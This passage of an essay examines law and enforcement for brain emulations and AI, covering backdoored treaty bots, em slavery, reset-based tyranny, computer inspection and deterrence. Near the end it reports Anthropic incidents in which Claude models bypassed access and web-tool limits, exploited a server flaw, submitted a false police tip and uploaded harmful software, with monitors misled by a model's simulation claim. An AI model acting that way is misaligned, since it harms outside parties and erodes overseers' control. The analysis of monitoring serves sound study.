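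The two sides could build the bot together and make sure both understood how it worked. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Northland's engineers might build a bot that enforces the treaty fairly for years and then obeys Northland when it hears a certain phrase. If the phrase has ten words from a list of 1,000, there are 10^30 possibilities, far too many for Southland to try.

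On 80,000 Hours, Shulman compared this to a foreign government buying Windows. The government's security agencies could search the software and reject it if they found a single backdoor, but they could not reliably find every one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both sides inspect all the data behind an AI model and retrain it themselves to see whether they got the same result. Shulman agreed that more records would give a cheat more chances to slip up, but noted that people have deliberately planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. Hidden flaws are also a problem for his own inspection teams. Southland may trust its inspector completely, but she runs inside a shared program, and a flaw there could let Northland alter what she sees or thinks.

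Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated side, Southland, could design the bot and the more sophisticated side, Northland, could inspect it. Southland would have little chance of hiding a trick from Northland, and Northland would have no chance to insert one. The method fails if Southland can't build a good enough bot. Northland might also find an honest mistake in the design, say nothing, and accept the bot because of it.

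Southland, the weaker side, might get further by having its AI models cross-examine Northland's more capable ones. Checking an argument is often easier than discovering it, so Southland's models might be able to catch Northland's in a lie. Shulman pointed to an experiment in which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested ways of getting correct programs without the backdoors. They made some progress, but some backdoors still got through.

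States could sign without being certain that the bot had no hidden flaw. Southland, for example, might reasonably accept a 5% chance of one to avoid a 20% chance of war. It would be more reluctant if the treaty put the bot in command of its weapons, since a flaw could then leave Southland defenceless. A bot used within one country is easier to trust, because the government may trust its builders. But Shulman warned that a contractor could supply an army with AI systems that changed sides on hearing a code word.

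### Why reaching a bargain is harder

Once the technology is mature, each country can train its own AI advisers and use them to check a proposed treaty. Agreement is hardest earlier, when one side is well ahead. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman noted that the side behind can't easily judge the leader's AI, and that the leader may refuse to hand it over for inspection because that would give away much of its bargaining power.

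Even with a perfect enforcer, the two sides would have to agree on terms. Suppose a treaty would save Northland and Southland a combined $100 billion a year in military spending, which they can divide however they like. A treaty bot could enforce an equal split or an 80-20 split, but that gives the countries no reason to agree on one. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help when talks fail because of bias or bad reasoning, as when both sides overestimate their strength and end up in a war more damaging than either expected. Talks can also fail when each side makes threats that are rational for it individually, and better information alone won't prevent those failures.

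Bostrom and Shulman think credible commitments could discourage aggressive bargaining, for instance if both countries bound themselves not to use threats. But a country could also use an enforcement bot to make a threat credible. If Northland bound itself to refuse anything less than $80 billion and Southland anything less than $50 billion, there would be no treaty even if both bots worked perfectly.

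## The view that whoever controls the computers would rule

Courts, loyal police and treaty bots would run on somebody's computers, and whoever controls a computer can usually stop or alter what it runs. Caplan and Karnofsky argue that this control could matter more than law. Caplan expects owners to use it to keep ems as slaves, while Karnofsky worries that a ruler could use it to stop a society from changing.

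### Obedient minds and tested quotas

Caplan (2016) wrote at Econlib that Hanson's analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and that economics has no standard theory of this. When the technology is new, humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Caplan doubts that most people would regard an em as human, and he expects their legal systems to take the same view. With no moral or legal barrier, creators would treat ems in whatever way paid best, which could include enslaving them.

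In his reply to Hanson, Caplan argues that slave owners often added rewards to their threats because they had poor information about what each worker could do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of the workforce, and an owner who doesn't know workers' limits will keep punishing people who are already doing their best. Copying would remove much of this problem. Caplan imagines an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, sees what they achieve, and then requires every later copy to do as well or suffer horrible pain.

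Suppose thirty copies of the em contract lawyer draft the same contract under threat of deletion, and the slowest takes 55 minutes. Her owner can then set a limit of an hour and be fairly sure that any copy who misses it was not trying. The owner would rarely have to carry out the threat, so ruling by terror would destroy few workers. But the next contract may be harder. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, objected that such information is reliable only if tasks are fairly uniform and remain so over long stretches of em time. Thirty hours of trials add 1% to the working time for 3,000 similar contracts, but multiply the time for a single unusual one about thirtyfold.

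Caplan also expects owners to choose docile minds, much as farmers breed docile animals. He notes in *Robin's Turing Test* that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". A slave who obeys without being broken saves the owner the expense of torture. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan goes further and predicts that humans would own the ems, who would own nothing and would not even form clans. Such a workforce would hardly ever fix prices or rebel. This prospect doesn't trouble Caplan because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

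### Whether fear gets good work

Hanson agrees that competition would select the most productive combination of mind, training and working conditions, but disagrees about what that combination would be. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argues that the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody motivates them with pain. He reads the research on motivation as showing that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work.

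Hanson also doubts that the best workers are "robot-like". In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he answers a similar worry from Scott Alexander by pointing out that breaks raise output even among motivated workers, and that a wandering mind may notice a problem nobody had asked about. A lawyer whose owner had removed these habits might obey perfectly but miss a flaw in a contract.

Caplan has a good answer to part of this. The research covers workers who were free to quit, so an employer who hurt them would lose them. The rarity of pain in modern offices is therefore weak evidence of how captives would respond to it. His example is the Soviet atomic bomb, which Stalin's scientists built quickly while fearing execution if they failed. But we can't tell from one case how much fear, rather than other motives, drove those scientists, and Hanson notes that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was generally unproductive.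 Caplan replies that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

The history of slavery offers more evidence. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* distinguishes several arrangements by who controls a worker's pain, actions and income. In mines and cotton fields, owners tended to control all three. Domestic slaves, and slaves whose jobs needed judgment or creativity, more often decided details themselves, rarely suffered pain and kept some of their earnings. Under a debt arrangement, the worker owes payments but chooses a job and a home. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, and thinks debt would give investors what they want without owning the worker.

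Caplan accepts that owners treated artisan and city slaves better, but he thinks this was because they couldn't tell how much these slaves could produce. Owners of copies could find this out through tests, which would remove that reason for kindness. Hanson's reason, that frightened people do careful work badly, would remain. Owners could test this by running some copied lawyers under threat and others with rewards, and they would then adopt whichever method was more profitable.

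Hanson's historical survey has weaknesses. It put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South, which Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects to at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also notes that well-developed credit markets helped Southerners buy slaves. The point about credit matters more for ems, because Hanson lists better credit markets among the forces that discourage slavery today. Hanson also found no data on docility, yet he mentions in his own summary of Southern prices that buyers paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away.

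Hanson draws partly on history to argue that low wages make slavery unprofitable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which landowners imposed mainly in the 16th century, when newly opened land made labour scarce and threatened to push up wages. Low wages remove the profit from withholding a worker's pay, but an owner might still profit by frightening her into working harder.

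In the running example, a lawyer costs $102 a year in hardware and training and earns $102, so an owner who gets ordinary work out of her makes no profit. If fear raises or lowers her output by 5%, the owner gains or loses about $5 a year. One supervisor on $102 a year for every twenty slaves would cost about $5 per slave, enough to cancel the gain. With margins this thin, as a commenter on *The Future of Slavery* observed, the choice between free and slave labour depends almost entirely on which produces more.

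Docility might save owners the cost of a supervisor, but Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that this leaves Caplan with a dilemma. Owners would rank docility above other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and then slaves would be a bad investment. If owners bred for docility anyway, they would lose the initiative that makes the best workers valuable.

The dilemma is less serious for routine jobs, where initiative matters little. Hanson concedes that some em jobs would probably suit full control and that, if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of them. The hour-long jobs he expects spurs to do would be the easiest to test and set quotas for, so Caplan's argument could apply to a large part of the economy even if Hanson is right about managers and inventors.

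### Whether courts would count ems as people

Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand can predict a price but not who owns what, so they can't be used to predict whether ems would be slaves or citizens. That would depend on law, and he expects the first ems to start with some protection, as well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers in a world that forbids slavery. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because early scanning would destroy the brain, the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

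A sensible lawyer would demand a contract before letting anyone scan her, but it would help her copies only while courts accepted them as parties to it, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change. An owner who wanted slaves could keep copying her scan without persuading a second volunteer.

Caplan thinks sympathy strongly influences the law and that ems would get very little of it. He expects people to treat them worse than other mammals and more like characters in video games. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as somebody turns out to be a machine. Hanson instead reads the research on law and economics as showing that efficiency usually decides who wins in court and that sympathy matters less. Television drama is weak evidence, and an early em would have friends and colleagues who had known her for years. Later copies, started by strangers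 for an hour's work, would have no such friends outside the server.

A legislature that cared nothing for ems might still grant them rights to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on human safety instead of AI welfare, and the rights they want for AIs are ones corporations already have. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, noting that slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. But if owners had already selected docile ems, legislators would have little to fear from them and therefore less reason to protect them.

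Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* says that by default, a company that owned AI workers as capable as humans would keep their earnings, and would delete any system that refused to work and train a more compliant one. The essay argues that economies built on unfree labour grow much more slowly than free ones. That gives a government a reason to forbid such labour, but an individual owner can still profit from it.

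The human owners in Caplan's scenario might also lose control. McCluskey calculated that if an owner checked on ordinary ems once a day, three or four years would pass for the ems between checks, about as long as merchants once waited to hear from sailors on the longest voyages. The owner would have to leave routine supervision to em managers, and McCluskey expects those managers to feel for em workers as human managers do for human workers. Power could then pass from the machines' legal owners to whoever runs them.

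### Resetting a society

A ruler who controls the computers may not need to frighten anyone. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian. The ruler obtains the source code for their virtual environment, or sends robots to alter the server, and adds a rule about who stays in power. When something is about to break the rule, the software blocks it or resets the whole community, including the people, to an earlier state. If residents had spent a year organising an uprising, a reset to a time before they thought of it would erase their memory of having tried.

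Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists the forces that have kept past societies changing: rulers die, new generations replace old ones, and governments can't see everything their subjects do. Digital people need not age, and the host of a virtual environment could monitor everything they do. The host could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo accidental changes. Such a regime could last as long as its servers, which might eventually be light years from anyone who wanted to interfere. Karnofsky adds that a society could use the same method to keep dictators out of power or to protect basic rights.

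In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson replied that Karnofsky seemed to picture the em world as an afterlife, where nothing people did affected the machinery that kept them running. In a competitive em economy, ems would build and cool the computers, supply the power and write the code. Resetting them would erase the skills they needed for this work. A lawyer who runs at a thousand times human speed and is reset to her state one calendar month earlier would lose about 83 years of practice and return to a trade that had changed completely.

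Spying and censorship would also reduce output. Spies produce nothing useful, and workers do their jobs worse without news and outside contacts. Hanson doubts that mind reading would help a regime much more than listening to everything people say, because rebels could still speak indirectly and the officials reading their minds might be lazy, corrupt or rebellious. If a rival's economy doubles every month, as Hanson assumes, and these precautions make the regime's economy grow 5% more slowly, a rival that starts out equal will be about one and a half times as large after a year and eight times as large after five.

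Karnofsky replied in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that a full reset was an extreme case. Software could reset all the minds but keep the results of research. This would make a reset much cheaper than Hanson suggests, at least for skills that people can learn from files. A restored lawyer could fit a subjective year of study into one night, at a hardware cost of about $100, and the owner could then copy her across the profession.

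It would help less with working relationships and unwritten know-how. Somebody would also have to decide which files she could see, since a full record of the missing month might describe the uprising. The censors would need to remember what they were hiding, so the regime could not reset everyone.

Karnofsky also argued that a regime might be able to lock in some things without becoming much less competitive. Modern regimes have differed widely in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining economically and militarily competitive with one another. Hanson had allowed that a ruler could fix details such as the colour of the ems' virtual wallpaper with little disadvantage. Locking in a state religion or a ruling family would probably be a greater handicap, but perhaps not enough for rivals to overtake the regime.

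Hanson's reply depends mainly on those rivals. He accepts that his argument fails under a world government, or where defence is so much easier than attack that a local regime can ignore outsiders, and says he worries about such cases. Karnofsky suggests several ways outside competition might end. The first country to develop AI that automates research might turn a few months' lead into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack.

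Hanson objected that, in that case, the danger comes from the absence of rivals and has little to do with resets. This goes too far, because a regime with no rivals can still lose its ruler to old age or pass to a reformer like Gorbachev, and resets could prevent both. Permanent rule therefore becomes much more likely when a regime both controls its subjects' minds and is free from outside attack. Neither writer estimates how likely that combination is.

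### Cheap obedience and cheap law

Competition would hurt a host that wasted output, but it would not hurt one that mistreated its ems without making them less productive, unless the ems could leave. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson, argues that they could leave because they would choose between servers. A host that charged too much would then lose most of its tenants, as a landlord would today.

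Other readers pointed out flaws in the comparison with landlords. A landlord tolerates a good tenant partly because replacing her is expensive, but a host could fill the space at once with a copy of the most productive and least demanding em available. Landlords also answer to governments, whereas lords who made the law on their own land often forbade their tenants to leave.

Because an em is software, she can move only if her host sends her file to another server, and the host can keep a copy. If the host does so when a lawyer moves, a second lawyer with the same memories and the same wish to leave stays behind. Karnofsky's hopeful scenario relies on regulation to deal with this problem, but even in that scenario the owner may stop running people when their prepaid contracts end.

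A host that no law restrains can keep order very cheaply. If one of 490,000 em lawyers refuses an instruction, the host can delete her and start an obedient copy on the same machine. Even losing an hour of her work costs only about one cent. But if the host breaks a promise to her, she needs a court that will hear her, evidence from a machine the host controls, and officers who can get into the building. Her low wage and the ease of replacing her don't make these any cheaper, and they leave her less able to pay for them.

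Karnofsky notes that a virtual environment could make assault impossible by never transmitting the signals that correspond to a punch. This would protect residents from one another with very little effort, but whoever wrote the software could still harm them. A server could go a century without a recorded assault, theft or strike while its residents had no chance of winning a case against its owner.

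Hanson's legal system could still be expensive to run even if obedience of this sort is easy to obtain, because protecting property among strangers includes protecting an em's earnings and mind from her own host. Hanson says that hidden slavery might be very hard to detect without continually inspecting every object that could house a computer.

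## Can offences inside computers be detected?

Suppose a thief runs a stolen copy of the em contract lawyer on a computer in his basement. To catch him, the police have to find the computer, gain access to it, read what is running on it, and recognise the lawyer as stolen. He escapes if they fail at any of these. If they succeed at each task nine times in ten, they catch about 66% of such thieves. If they find only one machine in ten and do everything else as well as before, they catch about 7%.

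Hanson expects evidence to be easier to gather, but most of his reasons, such as mind reading and saved states, concern examining what is on a computer. They do little to help police find a computer hidden in a basement.

### Why private computers would have to be open

Most serious crimes today leave a body, a loss or an angry victim that somebody will notice, but a captor could abuse or kill an em with no outward sign. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to govern what happens on any hardware able to house such minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They compare this oversight to child protection services.

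Theft gives states another reason to police the inside of computers. A clan of lawyers earns its income from its members' training, and much of a country's wealth might also consist of trained minds, so one act of piracy could take a large part of what a state owns. States would also have to enforce ordinary rules on wages, workplace safety, gambling and drugs inside computers once most citizens lived there. They might even have to enforce some rules inside a single mind. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "mind crime" for the abuse of minds that a very capable AI creates within its own thoughts. An em with an ordinary human brain presumably couldn't do this.

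Child protection officers rely on teachers, doctors and neighbours to tell them that something looks wrong, and seldom search homes at random. A captive em may have no such people around it, so inspectors would have to search computers without any particular suspicion, and most of the owners would be innocent.

Inspectors would also be dangerous, because an official with full access to a city's private machines could steal saved states worth a fortune in an afternoon.

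### Finding the machine and getting in

Early ems would be almost impossible to hide because they would use so much power. The 2026 estimate is that a single em would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to about 700 watts, so even the smallest such machine could draw about 7 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes.

A stolen em becomes easy to hide by the time running one costs $100 a year. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, $100 buys 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so the em can't draw more than 114 watts on average, about as much as an incandescent light bulb. One stolen lawyer wouldn't stand out on a private house's electricity meter, though a thousand still would. Since running costs fall roughly in line with speed, a captor who didn't need his prisoner to work could run her at a hundredth of human speed on about one watt.

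Pirates who want to make money have to sell something, which gives the police another way to find them. If a firm has 1,000 registered lawyers and delivers as much work as 1,200, an auditor can ask who did the rest. This would catch a good deal of commercial copying without a search for hardware, but it would miss people who hold an em for her secrets or out of cruelty, because they sell no work.

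Once the police have found a machine, its owner may refuse to give them access, or wipe it when they arrive. Wiping it would destroy the evidence and kill any mind without a backup elsewhere, so a clumsy raid could lead to the deaths of the people it was meant to rescue. Requiring every computer to have a permanent backdoor for inspectors could avoid this, but thieves would look for it too.

Encryption hides stored ems better than running ones. A computer normally has to decrypt an em to run her, so an inspector with full access to the machine can see her. An encrypted saved state on a disk looks like random numbers, and the inspector can't tell whether it holds a stolen em or family photographs.

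Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Homomorphic encryption could do this by letting a computer work on data without decrypting it. So far it has been much slower than ordinary computing. If it raised the cost of running an em a thousandfold, from $100 to $100,000 a year, a pirate would spend that much to run a lawyer who earned $102 a year. Routine labour would not be worth hiding this way, though a valuable secret might be.

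### An inspector who forgets

Few owners would want a stranger to read all their files. A human officer who searched the lawyer's office would learn her clients' secrets and could not be made to forget them. The police spur from *Rules* avoids this by ending if its search finds nothing illegal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar inspector, which would have full access, report whether criminal activity is taking place and then discard its memories.

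To search a lawyer's computer, the police might start a copy of an inspector they have already tested, from a saved state, on a connected machine. The copy reads any files it chooses for an hour, answers yes or no on whether it found evidence of an offence, and is then deleted. The police can start the next search from the same saved state, so no inspector carries one owner's secrets into another's files.

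Where the inspector runs matters a great deal. If she runs on the suspect's own computer, he controls everything she sees and could show her a convincing simulation of an honest office. He could also stop her and send a "no" in her name. If she runs on a police computer, the suspect has to hand over his private files and cannot verify that the police later delete them. A sealed machine that neither side could open alone would avoid both problems, but both sides would have to trust its builder, as with Hanson's safe for settling disputes about secrets.

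The police also need a report they can rely on. They can't treat silence as a sign of innocence, because an owner could cause it by destroying the inspector during her search. A message that she found no offence would have to be signed with a key that only the sealed machine holds, and the police would have to investigate whenever no message came.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest making the inspector's source code open, so that all parties can check how it works. This suits an inspector written as a readable program better than it suits an em, whose "code" is mostly a brain scan that nobody fully understands. Publishing the scan would also let criminals practise deceiving her. The police could instead publish a fingerprint of her saved state, a short number computed from the whole file that would almost certainly change if anybody altered any part of it. A matching fingerprint would prove that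 the inspector in the machine was the one the police had tested, but not that she was honest.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the police may choose the questions. Suppose they can ask whether the lawyer has written to anyone on a given list, and can change the list for each search. If she has written to one of a million dissidents, twenty answers are enough to identify that person. The length of a search could also reveal something, since an inspector who finishes early has probably found less to read. The law would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, limit the number of searches and make every search take the same amount of time.

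Corruption is harder to rule out. An inspector who will end within the hour has little use for a bribe, but a suspect could offer to keep a copy of her running, or persuade her that what she sees is legal. Shulman's resets ensure that the next inspector starts afresh, but they also prevent the police from asking the last one why she said "no". The police would have to test inspectors by planting offences for them to find. If an inspector found 180 out of 200, the police could estimate that she detects about 90% of offences like those.

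### What it would cost to watch everyone

Shulman's monitors, one for every resident, would take up half of all computing if they ran at the residents' speed. Reviewing only a share s of residents' time adds s to the cost of running the residents, which gives:

monitors' share of all computing = s ÷ (1 + s)

Hardware for the 490,000 em lawyers costs $49 million a year. Monitoring them all the time would cost another $49 million, while reviewing 1% of their time would cost $490,000, or a dollar per lawyer. If inspectors could skim a recorded hour in six minutes, they could cover 10% of the lawyers' time for the same $490,000.

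Governments in the European Union spend a little under 1% of GDP on police and about 0.3% on courts, according to Eurostat. Since hardware makes up nearly all of the lawyers' costs, reviewing 1% of their time would cost about the same share of their trade's income as the share of GDP that these governments spend on police. But police budgets also pay for patrols, emergencies and investigations, and the inspections would add to whatever an em society spent on those. Monitoring everyone all the time would cost around fifty times as much as the police do now, relative to the size of the economy.

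How much crime a 1% review would catch depends mostly on how long the crime lasts. If one inspection catches an offence with probability d, and the inspections are independent, then:

probability that n inspections catch it = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If inspectors watch each machine for 1% of the year, they can make about 88 one-hour inspections of it. If an inspector has only a 5% chance of recognising a captive in an hour, an owner who holds one all year faces a 99% chance of discovery. But if the offence takes an hour and leaves no record, an inspector has only a 1% chance of watching at the time and a 5% chance of recognising it, so the owner is caught about once in 2,000 offences. Compulsory records would help by letting inspectors look back, provided that owners couldn't edit them.

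The formula also assumes that each inspector's mistakes are unrelated to the others', but copies of one inspector share her blind spots. If she always overlooks one way of hiding captives, and a fifth of captors use it, 88 copies of her will never catch more than 80% of captors. Inspectors from unrelated clans would do better.

False alarms grow in proportion to both the population and the number of inspections per person. With 88 inspections each, the 490,000 lawyers would undergo about 43 million a year. If the inspectors wrongly report an offence once in 10,000 searches, they will make about 4,300 false accusations a year. If one lawyer in 10,000 is guilty, there are only 49 offenders to find. Doubling the inspections would double the false alarms but find almost no new captors, since the police already catch 99% of them.

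At about a cent an hour for hardware, the police could spend ten hours investigating each false alarm for roughly $500 a year in total. The greater harm is to the innocent. To check an accusation properly, somebody has to look at the evidence and remember it, so each year almost 1% of the lawyers could lose the privacy that the forgetful inspector was supposed to protect. A second inspector who also forgets could screen out most false alarms, but only if she wasn't a copy of the first, since a copy would probably make the same mistake.

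### Recognising an offence

An inspector who reaches the thief's basement may see only a lawyer drafting contracts. The lawyer may believe she works in an ordinary office for an ordinary employer. Asking her whether she is content won't show whether an offence has occurred, because Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it or has picked an unusually compliant person to copy. The inspector needs to know which copies have permission to run, perhaps from signed records that the clan and the authorities share.

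Hanson thinks conspirators could easily get past a listening program of less than human intelligence by using the same indirect talk that would defeat surface mind reading. Copies would be especially good at such talk. Two copies of the lawyer could agree to raise their prices by mentioning a childhood holiday that only their clan remembers. An inspector from another clan would take this for small talk, while one from their own clan would understand it but might side with them. Human-level inspectors would probably catch more than a simple program, but they would cost about as much to run as the people they watched.

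A recent case shows how hard recognition can be even when the other three tasks are done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes misbehaviour by the company's Claude models. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

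According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

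*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was running the test itself, so it did not have to find or break into a hidden machine. But web agents routinely fill in forms, and only someone who knew that the murder was real and the information false would see anything wrong. The spam filter kept the harm small, but it also prevented anyone at the police department from noticing the tip and complaining. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, 72 days would be nearly 200 subjective years.

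Anthropic had already done a much larger search for worse offences. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had searched about 481 million transcripts, the written records of what its models did. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

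This is encouraging for monitoring with limited resources, because the intensive reading covered only about 2% of the records. But a two-stage search can find only what gets past the first stage. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some with internet access, including one of the four incidents, from January, which did not come to light for about seven months. Anthropic also published the results of the big search before it found the false tip, a much milder kind of misbehaviour.

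Reading a mind's reasoning did not settle what it had intended either. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers tested the explanation by restarting the models from points in the record and changing the evidence they saw, much as a court might restart an em from a saved state. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded harmful software to a public library of programs. When restarted, it carried on even after the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the original incident but continued the attack in most of the reruns.

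Some of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the event, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's account that it was in a simulation. A forgetful inspector who listened to a plausible suspect could make the same mistake, and nobody could question her about it afterwards. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, so models in those tests can no longer send a false tip to a real police force.

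## Does punishment deter minds that can be copied?

Catching offenders discourages others only if capture costs them something. The usual way to work out how much it must cost comes from Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit crimes for the same reason they take jobs, because they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. Suppose an offence brings a gain g, the chance of capture and conviction is p, and the punishment is a fine of F. Someone who cares only about the average result will offend when:

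g > pF

The em contract lawyer, for example, can sell a client's secrets for $500. If the police catch half of all sellers, any fine above $1,000 makes the sale a loss on average. If they catch one in a hundred, the fine has to be above $50,000.

### Why rare detection looks cheap

Both policies deter the same people, but one costs far more. Suppose 10,000 lawyers have a chance to sell secrets each year, and an audit that always exposes a seller costs $10. Auditing half of the lawyers costs $50,000 a year, while auditing 1% of them costs $1,000. The fines themselves cost society almost nothing, because somebody else receives whatever the offender pays. Becker wrote the total loss from crime as a sum:

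loss = net harm from offences + cost of catching and convicting offenders + social cost of punishments

Lowering the probability of being caught (p) and raising the fine (F) in proportion reduces the middle term, the cost of enforcement, without changing the other terms. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few offenders and impose very large fines on them.

Becker gave reasons for not going that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. Early estimates for seven American felonies also suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means offenders like risk and would rather face a 1% chance of losing $50,000 than an even chance of losing $1,000. Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026) reports that Doleac,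 also an economist, thinks governments have invested too much in long sentences and too little in solving crimes quickly and consistently.

Copies would change Becker's calculation. The police either catch a human criminal or they don't, but a clan with 1,000 members selling secrets, each at a 1% risk of being caught, can expect to lose about ten of them and plan for that. Because the clan's losses are so predictable, its appetite for risk matters much less, so heavy fines with rare detection might deter a clan better than they deter a person. The clan would have to be able to pay the fines, though, and a single em usually can't.

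### Offenders with nothing to take

Becker accepted that fines can't do the whole job when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. He cited a study in which about half of the people convicted of misdemeanours could not pay. Economists call such offenders judgment-proof. If W is everything a court can take from someone, a fine above W frightens her no more than W does, and she offends when:

g > p × (F or W, whichever is smaller)

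An em on $102 a year has hardly any wealth (W). If the lawyer has $20 in savings, no fine will stop her from selling secrets for $500, even if the police catch every seller. If the court can also recover the $500, the sale still pays unless the police catch more than 96% of sellers. Becker suggested letting poor offenders pay in instalments, but an em who could save $2 a year would need 500 years of her own life to pay off $1,000. Because F can't rise much above zero, the only way to deter her is to raise p, which costs more than raising a fine.

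A spur with ten minutes left is harder still to punish. She owns nothing, she will have ended before any trial, and deleting her early would take only ten minutes from her. But she also has little use for the $500 she might gain from a crime. Unless somebody offers her a longer life, she will usually offend to benefit someone who outlasts her, such as her employer or her clan. A court can fine them, but if she acts out of anger or principle, there may be nobody to fine.

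The court could start another copy of the spur from a saved state and punish that copy. If the state was saved before the offence, the copy did not commit it. The threat might still deter a spur who cared about her copies, but the court would have to punish someone who is innocent in the ordinary sense. Becker wrote only about humans, so these applications to ems are inferences from his model.

### Deletion, slowing and a ban on copying

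*Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* (Friedman, 1995) ranks punishments by their cost per unit of loss to the offender. A fine wastes almost nothing. Execution takes a life without giving anyone else anything in return, and imprisonment takes away liberty and also costs the public money. From 1718, the English government paid merchants £3 for each convict they shipped to America. A French prison of the period cost about £4 per prisoner per year, which Friedman thinks was more than England was willing to pay.

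The same reasoning makes prison look bad for ems too, given Hanson's assumptions about hardware. Running a prisoner costs $100 in hardware for every year she experiences, which is nearly a worker's whole wage. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-year sentence would be over in about four days but still cost about $1,000.

Deleting a digital mind costs almost nothing, and the machine can run another worker at once. How much deletion deters depends on what survives. If the offender has a backup from five minutes earlier, or thinks of her other copies as herself, she loses very little. Destroying every archive and copy is an execution, possibly of thousands of people, and judges may refuse to order it. English juries often avoided the death penalty when stealing 40 shillings' worth of goods from a house could mean hanging. One jury valued gold rings and jewellery worth more than £300 to their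 owners at 39 shillings. In the records Friedman uses, fewer than one in six people facing capital charges for property crimes were hanged.

A court could slow a convict down instead. If she ran at human speed for a calendar year while her colleagues ran a thousand times faster, they would live a thousand years without her. This would be a kind of exile, and it would cost less than running her at full speed. She would also be too slow to keep up with any conspiracy. But the slowdown would not feel unpleasant while it lasted, and an em who was already planning a slow retirement might not mind it.

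A ban on copying would mostly hurt investors. Spurs do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, so a lawyer who could make no new ones would soon have no business. With 490,000 lawyers each earning $2 a year towards the cost of training, her backers would lose $980,000 a year, which gives them a reason to check her character before paying for her training. But the ban would be as hard to enforce as any other limit on copying.

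### Making the clan pay

Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018) describes the clan liability of older legal systems as one way to deal with criminals who were good at hiding themselves or their assets. Bostrom and Shulman argue that related copies might similarly share legal responsibilities, because the law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two recent copies may be more alike than a person and her much younger self. The copies might also share rights, such as the ownership of their ideas.

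A clan of 100,000 lawyers who each earn $2 above their hardware costs could raise $200,000 a year. A $1,000 fine would cost each of them one cent. Spreading the fine across the clan makes it collectable but does not deter the seller, who gains $500 and loses a cent, so the clan has to watch its members and punish them itself.

A clan of copies would be well placed to police its members, who would know one another's habits and secrets better than any police force could. One copy's conduct is also evidence about the rest. If a copy sells secrets an hour after splitting from the others, they would probably have done the same in her place, so the clan should look closely at any who face the same temptation. If she split from them twenty years ago, her conduct is much weaker evidence about them. A fair law might therefore reduce copies' liability for one another as they diverge.

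Even a recent copy can reasonably object that evidence of what she would have done doesn't show that she did anything. Most of the 100,000 lawyers would not have known about the sale or been able to stop it, and they did not choose the other copies. Charging them a cent each seems easier to justify than deleting or slowing them.

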